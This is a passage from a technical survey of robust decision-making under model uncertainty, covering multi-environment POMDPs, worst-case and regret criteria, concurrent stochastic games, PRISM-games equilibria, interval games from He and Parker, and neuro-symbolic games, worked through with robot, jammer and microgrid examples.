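| Rocks, 3 × 3 grid | 574 | 35 | 5 | Out of time | 784 s |

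The longest task solved had seven steps. The number of steps affected the running time most, because a plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations. With seven actions and three observations, a five-step task already has more than 10¹⁰² deterministic plans.

Larger problems require giving up the search for the best policy. Brice and colleagues describe a method that does this, from *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025). Hidden-model POMDPs are multi-environment POMDPs whose environments all share the same observation function. The method considers only policies with limited memory. It repeatedly finds the environment in which the current policy does worst and adjusts the policy to do better there. The evaluation step gives a worst-case value for the resulting policy, but a policy with more memory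 might do better.

### Which guarantee to ask for

Brice and colleagues argue for judging a policy by its worst case when several models are plausible and nobody can justify a probability for each. Averaging over the models with an arbitrary prior can hide poor performance in one of them. Bovy and colleagues also avoid a prior because it would favour some experts over others.

A prior is easiest to justify when its probabilities are measured frequencies. If a shop's records show that 5% of its customers belong to one group, the average over groups predicts how the recommender will do overall, and a policy designed for the worst group may serve the other 95% badly. By contrast, if an engineer considers a building layout 5% likely and the building does have that layout, a robot whose policy fails there will fail every day.

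A worst-case guarantee also depends on a judgement about likelihood, because the engineer has to decide which environments to list. Adding a single environment can lower the guarantee to zero, even if she thinks that environment is very improbable. Averaging over a prior avoids this problem, since an environment with probability 0.001 can change the average success probability by at most 0.001.

Other criteria lie between the two. Steimle and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, mention several, including percentiles and maximum regret. Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves in an environment and the best that any policy could achieve there. For the robot with the defective door, three criteria lead to three different policies:

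| Criterion | Probability of choosing door a | Success in environment 1 | Success in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst case | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lowest maximum regret | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Highest average, equal prior | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The worst-case policy gives up two thirds of the achievable success probability in environment 1 to protect the robot in environment 2, where even the best policy succeeds only half the time. An engineer who roughly knows the prior can also take the worst case over a range of priors. If environment 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, always choosing door a succeeds with an average probability of at least 0.4. Bovy and colleagues' definition allows such restricted sets of beliefs, although their algorithm assumes the adversary can choose any probabilities for the listed environments.

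None of these criteria protects the agent if the true environment is missing from the list. Suppose the robot with two sound doors runs 249 tests, which should reduce its risk of choosing the wrong door to one in a million. In the true environment, however, the test leaves the robot in place with probability 0.55, and door b is the right one. Most results will probably still be "stayed in place", which points to environment 1, so the robot chooses door a and fails in about 94% of runs. Its final belief typically favours environment 1 by odds of millions to one, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed environments with each other.

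The engineer can still detect the mistake from the data. If environment 1 were the true one, the robot would stay in place in about 166 of the 249 tests. The actual number will be around 137, almost four standard deviations lower. Environment 2 fits even worse. The engineer can therefore have the robot check whether any listed environment explains its observations, and stop if none does. This check works only if the missing environment behaves differently during the tests. If it differs only in what lies behind the doors, the robot has no warning before it chooses.

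## Robots and radio transmitters that share an environment with other agents

If another agent follows one of a few known policies, a list of candidate environments can represent it. Often, though, the engineer knows only which actions the other agent can take, and can use a stochastic game to model it as a player that makes its own choices. In each state s, the players choose actions a₁ and a₂, and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a₁, a₂, s′).

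In a turn-based game, only one player chooses in each state. The game between an agent and nature in a robust MDP is turn-based. In a concurrent game, several players choose at the same time without seeing each other's choices, as when two robots enter a crossing from different sides.

### Why simultaneous choices require randomness

Suppose a transmitter has one time slot to send a message on one of two channels, and a jammer can block one of the channels. When unblocked, channel 1 delivers the message with probability 0.9 and channel 2 with probability 0.6.

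| | Jammer blocks channel 1 | Jammer blocks channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Send on channel 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Send on channel 2 | 0.6 | 0 |

This is a matrix game in which the transmitter picks a row to maximize the entry and the jammer picks a column to minimize it. A transmitter that always uses the same channel has no guaranteed chance of success, because the jammer may block that channel. If it uses channel 1 with probability x, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − x) when the jammer blocks channel 1 and 0.9x when the jammer blocks channel 2. The smaller of these probabilities is largest at x = 0.4, where both equal 0.36. The jammer can hold the transmitter to 0.36 by blocking channel 1 with probability 0.6, so 0.36 is the value of the game. With more actions, a linear program finds the value and the best probabilities.

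The result depends on who sees what:

| Information | Value |
|---|---|
| The jammer sees the transmitter's choice first | 0 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | 0.36 |
| The transmitter sees the jammer's choice first | 0.6 |

In a turn-based game, neither player needs randomness for such objectives, because the other player will see each choice anyway. A turn-based model of simultaneous decisions can therefore give the wrong answer. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues compared the two kinds of model in *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, using a market where two investors both earn less if they cash in during the same month. Over three months, the first investor could guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 in the turn-based model and about 4.33 in the concurrent one. To guarantee the higher profit, the first investor invests in the first month with probability 0.495, so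 the rival can't be sure of matching that choice.

When agents choose simultaneously, almost-sure and limit-sure success can also differ, although they coincide in robust MDPs. Suppose a transmitter has one channel, which always delivers unless jammed, and a jammer has power for a single pulse. In each slot, the transmitter sends or waits. A message sent during the pulse is lost for good, but if the transmitter waits during the pulse, it can send safely afterwards. A transmitter that sends with probability 0.01 in each slot fails with probability at most 0.01, and a lower sending probability reduces the risk further. But if it never sends, the message is never delivered, and if it has any chance of sending in some slot, the jammer can jam that slot. The value is therefore 1, but no policy attains it.

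### What a coalition can guarantee

The model checker PRISM-games extends PRISM to stochastic games. Its queries name a coalition, meaning the players who work together. For two robots that move over a grid towards separate goals, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, give the example

⟨⟨rbt1⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ ¬crash U≤10 goal1 ].

The result is the highest probability that robot 1 can guarantee of reaching its goal within ten steps without crashing, whatever robot 2 does. PRISM-games merges the coalition into one player and everyone else into an opponent with exactly the opposite aim, which makes the game zero-sum.

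The program then runs value iteration, but solves a matrix game in each state instead of taking a maximum over actions. Each entry of the matrix is the average value one step ahead for one combination of actions. For example, if the transmitter with two channels has two slots, the calculation starts with the last slot, whose value is 0.36. In the first slot, a blocked message is therefore worth 0.36 instead of 0. Sending on an unblocked channel 1 is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.936, and sending on an unblocked channel 2 is worth 0.744. The matrix game for the first slot has a value of 0.59.

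For a requirement without a deadline, the rounds continue until the values converge, and the usual stopping rule is as unsafe as it is for MDPs. Solving the matrix games takes most of the running time. The first concurrent version of PRISM-games handled models with up to about three million states and took a little over an hour on the largest.

In one of its case studies, a user could obtain services from three providers that share information about customers who don't pay. In the concurrent model, the user could obtain more unpaid services by making several requests at once, before the providers could warn each other. This was impossible in the earlier turn-based model, where each transaction had to finish before the next began.

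### An incentive to cheat in a microgrid

A coalition query can also show whether agents have a reason to follow the rules. PRISM's case study *Microgrid Demand Side Management* models households that share a local electricity supply. A manager contacts one household at a time, so the game is turn-based. Under the agreed rule, a household with a job to run starts it if the current cost is below a limit, and otherwise starts it with a fixed probability. Earlier simulations had shown that this rule reduces peak demand if every household follows it.

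The model covers two to seven households over three days. At each step, a household whose job is running receives a value of 1/n, where n is the number of jobs running. If only one neighbour's job is running and a household starts its own, that household receives 1/2 instead of 0, and the neighbour's value falls from 1 to 1/2.

The researchers computed what coalitions of different sizes could gain by ignoring the limit. Single households and small coalitions could guarantee more per household than any larger coalition, so they had an incentive to cheat. The researchers then let the manager cancel one job per step whenever the cost exceeded the limit. With this penalty, full cooperation became the best option, and a household that cheated risked a much lower value.

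In the query, the manager is an opponent of the cheating coalition, so it may cancel whichever job hurts the cheaters most. A manager that didn't know who was cheating and cancelled jobs at random might deter them less.

### Equilibria between agents with different goals

Two delivery robots usually have different goals rather than opposite ones, and treating them as enemies ignores what they could achieve together. The 2020 paper therefore added Nash equilibria to PRISM-games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. PRISM-games requires this condition to hold in every state, not only at the start.

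In one example, two users share a radio channel, and each has enough energy for one transmission. If both transmit at once, each transmission succeeds with probability q. If the users only want their messages delivered, one can wait for the other, and both succeed with probability 1. This gives two equilibria, one for each order. If each user instead wants to be among the first to transmit successfully, both transmit immediately, and each succeeds with probability q.

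When there are several equilibria, PRISM-games selects one with the highest total for the two sides, called a social-welfare equilibrium. The query

⟨⟨rbt1 : rbt2⟩⟩max=? ( P[F goal1] + P[F goal2] )

returns the sum of the two robots' success probabilities in such an equilibrium. The result can be as high as 2.

Finding an equilibrium with the best total is harder than solving a zero-sum game, because the program has to list the equilibria at each state and compare their totals. In one family of test games, a game with eight actions per player had 6,051 equilibria, which took 1.8 seconds to find. With 12 actions per player, there were 523,251, which took almost two hours. A model checker may have to solve such a game for every state in every round.

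### Ranges in a zero-sum game

All these results assume exact transition probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) replaces them with ranges. In its interval games, each combination of state and joint action has its own set of permitted distributions.

In the zero-sum case, worst-case analysis can treat the opponent as also choosing the unknown probabilities, because both choices minimise the agent's probability of success. Suppose the transmitter's channel 1, when unblocked, delivers with a probability between 0.6 and 0.95, while channel 2 still delivers with probability 0.6. In the worst case, channel 1 also delivers with probability 0.6, so the best policy is to use each channel half the time, which guarantees a delivery probability of 0.3. The earlier policy, which uses channel 1 with probability 0.4, guarantees only 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, because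 the jammer can block channel 2.

He and Parker prove that the interval game has the same value as an ordinary concurrent game in which nature moves at extra states, as in the game version of a robust MDP. The program does not have to build these states. For each joint action, it finds nature's choice with the same greedy procedure as for interval MDPs, enters the resulting averages in a matrix, and solves the matrix game with a linear program. The value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players.

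The method requires every possible transition to have a lower bound above zero. It also ignores links between the probabilities for different joint actions, so the guarantee can be pessimistic.

### Nature as a third player

If the two players have different goals, nature can't simply join one of them. He and Parker make it a third player that minimises the sum of the other two players' results. An equilibrium of this three-player game isn't necessarily stable in other permitted environments, as their example with two players and two actions shows. The first number in each cell is player 1's result, and p lies between 0.2 and 0.4:

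| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

If both choose B, the sum is 1 + p, so nature picks p = 0.2 and the players get 0.4 and 0.8. Switching to A would give player 1 only 0.2 and player 2 only 0.7, so neither switches. But if p is really 0.4, player 2 gets 0.6 and would gain by switching.

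He and Parker define a robust equilibrium as one in which no player can gain by deviating in any permitted environment. Their algorithm first lists the equilibria of the game with nature as a third player, then filters them. For each candidate and each player, it fixes the other player's policy and builds an interval MDP whose reward is the gain from deviating. If the best-case value of this MDP is above zero for either player, the algorithm discards the candidate. For requirements without a deadline, it allows a small tolerance. In the example, the algorithm discards "both choose B" and keeps "both choose A", which gives a total of 2.

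Among the remaining equilibria, the algorithm picks the one with the highest worst-case total. The guarantee covers this total but not each player's share. For example, if "both choose B" had passed, the algorithm would have reported 0.4 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, although player 2 could get as little as 0.6.

Sometimes no robust equilibrium exists. Suppose only player 2's action affects player 2's result, and its two actions succeed with probabilities p and q, whose ranges overlap. Whatever strategy player 2 uses, it could do better with a different one in some permitted environment.

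The robot at the junction has the same problem even without a second agent. Its short cut succeeds with a probability between 0.75 and 0.94, and its detour with probability 0.8. The detour has the better worst case, but if the short cut's true probability is 0.94, the robot would gain by switching. In a robust equilibrium, no player would gain by switching policies, whatever the true probabilities are, so choosing the policy with the best worst case isn't always enough. He and Parker state that in zero-sum games the robust equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal worst-case policies, but the junction is a counterexample if it is treated as a game whose second player has no choices. Their method for computing zero-sum values doesn't depend on this statement.

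### Running times and values with ranges

He and Parker added their method to PRISM-games and tested it on existing models, replacing each uncertain probability with a range, usually the original value plus or minus 0.01. The table shows zero-sum results for robot 1, which must reach its goal without crashing, and for a transmitter that must deliver at least half its messages despite a jammer. Each robot's deadline equals the width of the grid. The robot times don't include building the model.

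| Model | States | Value, exact | Value, ranges | Time, exact | Time, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 4 × 4 grid | 226 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.05 s | 0.09 s |
| Robots, 8 × 8 grid | 3,970 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 s | 0.97 s |
| Robots, 12 × 12 grid | 20,450 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 3.90 s | 7.21 s |
| Jamming, 6 slots | 531 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.32 s | 0.46 s |
| Jamming, 12 slots | 1,623 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.39 s | 2.94 s |

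An uncertainty of one percentage point in each step lowers the guarantee by ten points on the largest grid, because the errors add up over 12 steps.

Adding ranges at most doubled the running time, except in a few short runs, such as the last one in the table, where the time slightly more than doubled. The largest zero-sum model, with 2.2 million states, describes Aloha, a protocol in which users of a shared radio channel wait a random time after a failed transmission. One Aloha query took less time with ranges, 4,261 seconds instead of 4,670, because the values settled in fewer rounds. The number of actions affected running times more than the number of states did.

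The program stops when the values barely change, and He and Parker acknowledge that this gives no error bound for requirements without a deadline. Results for costs also need particular care. On the largest grid, the expected number of steps that robot 1 needs fell from 13.15 with exact probabilities to 12.84 with ranges. A true worst case can't be lower than the exact result, because the ranges include the original probabilities. Nature apparently minimised the number of steps in these runs, which helped the robot, so 12.84 is not a guarantee for a robot that should arrive quickly.

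Equilibria took much longer to compute. In the next table, the values are sums of the two robots' success probabilities:

| Grid | Value, exact | Value, ranges | Time, exact | Time, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 0.26 s | 0.60 s |
| 8 × 8 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.03 s | 54.74 s |
| 12 × 12 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 8.55 s | 2,895.60 s |

On the largest grid, adding ranges made the computation about 340 times slower. When the robots instead had to minimise their expected numbers of steps, the algorithm found no robust equilibrium.

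The values are hard to reconcile with the zero-sum results. In an equilibrium, a robot never gets less than it can guarantee alone, and on the 12-by-12 grid robot 1 could guarantee 0.52 with exact probabilities. If the model and deadline are the same, the two robots' values should therefore sum to at least 0.52, but the reported sum is 0.49. The two sets of runs may differ in a setting that the tables don't list, so the running times are more reliable than the values for this comparison.

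He and Parker report solving equilibrium problems with up to about 0.4 million states within two hours. This figure comes from an Aloha model, but elsewhere the paper gives that model's size as 72,566 states, so the practical limit may be lower.

### Agents that perceive through neural networks

So far, the players have observed the state directly, but a car or drone often relies on a neural network to turn sensor data into a category, such as "obstacle near" or "path clear". *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) defines neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic games, which include such networks in the model. Each agent has a neural-network classifier that maps the states of all the agents and the environment to a percept, which the agent stores. Ordinary program rules then determine which actions are available and how the agent's own state changes.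 The networks only classify the surroundings, unlike Bacci and Parker's, which choose the actions.

The environment can be continuous, but a classifier has finitely many outputs, so it divides the environment into finitely many regions, each with a single percept. The model also includes classification errors. If the classifier labels some nearby obstacles "path clear", the game contains states in which the agent acts on that mistake. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) introduced the model for two agents with opposite aims. It also notes that no general algorithm exists for computing values and policies in games with partial observation.

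*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to games in which agents have different goals and the number of steps is fixed. It considers both Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring it.

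They prove that working backwards from the last step can produce arbitrarily bad equilibria. A small example shows how this can happen. Robot 1 can stop, which gives the two robots rewards of 2 and 0, or continue to a second stage with two equilibria:

| Equilibrium of the second stage | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1,003 | 1,004 |
| Second | 3 | 1,000 | 1,003 |

A program that works backwards selects the first equilibrium because its total is higher. Robot 1 then prefers to stop, and the total is 2. If the program had selected the second equilibrium, robot 1 would have continued and the total would have been 1,003. PRISM-games also selects the highest total state by state, so it can also end up with a lower total overall. Yan and colleagues therefore propose an approximation algorithm that improves the equilibrium by repeatedly solving nonlinear optimisation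 problems.

### Opponents, equilibrium players and learned agents

A trained agent usually does not try to defeat the robots around it, and nothing ensures that its policy belongs to an equilibrium. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each keeps to its own left or right. They pass if both choose the same side and otherwise block each other. The robot's best policy depends on what the engineer assumes about the other one:

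| Assumption about the other robot | Policy | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|
| It may do anything | Left or right with equal probability | 0.5 |
| It plays the equilibrium "both keep left" | Left | 1 |
| It keeps right with probability 0.8 to 0.9 | Right | At least 0.8 |

The first guarantee also holds for a learned agent, because it covers everything the other robot could do. But it is cautious, and here it gives up much of the success that the robots could easily achieve. It also holds only if the other agent can't predict the random choice. A jammer that detects a transmission quickly enough to block it is playing the turn-based game, where the transmitter's guarantee is 0.

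The equilibrium value holds only if both robots follow the computed policies. "Both keep right" is an equally good equilibrium, and a robot trained elsewhere may have learned it. If the other robot keeps right with probability 0.8 to 0.9, a robot that keeps left passes at most 20% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to assume an equilibrium when one engineer programs both robots, or when a protocol or traffic rule specifies which equilibrium to follow.

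If the engineer has a learned agent's network, she can put its policy into the model, which leaves an MDP for her own robot. If she can only observe the agent, she can estimate a range for each of its action probabilities, as in the third row of the table. A guarantee based on these ranges is valid only while the agent keeps the policy she observed. If the agent is still learning, it may adapt to the new robot, and its past action frequencies are then weak evidence of what it will do next.

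Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning trains policies for similar games from sampled runs. It can handle larger problems because it doesn't have to solve a game in every state, but He and Parker note that such methods offer neither model checking nor verification guarantees. If the model is small enough to check, an engineer can combine the approaches by training her robot's policy and then checking it. Once the policy is fixed, only the other agents and nature still have choices to make. If the policy has no memory and the other agents are treated as one opponent, the result is an interval MDP. PRISM's Pminmin query then gives the probability of success that the policy guarantees whatever the other agents and nature choose, without solving a matrix game or finding an equilibrium.
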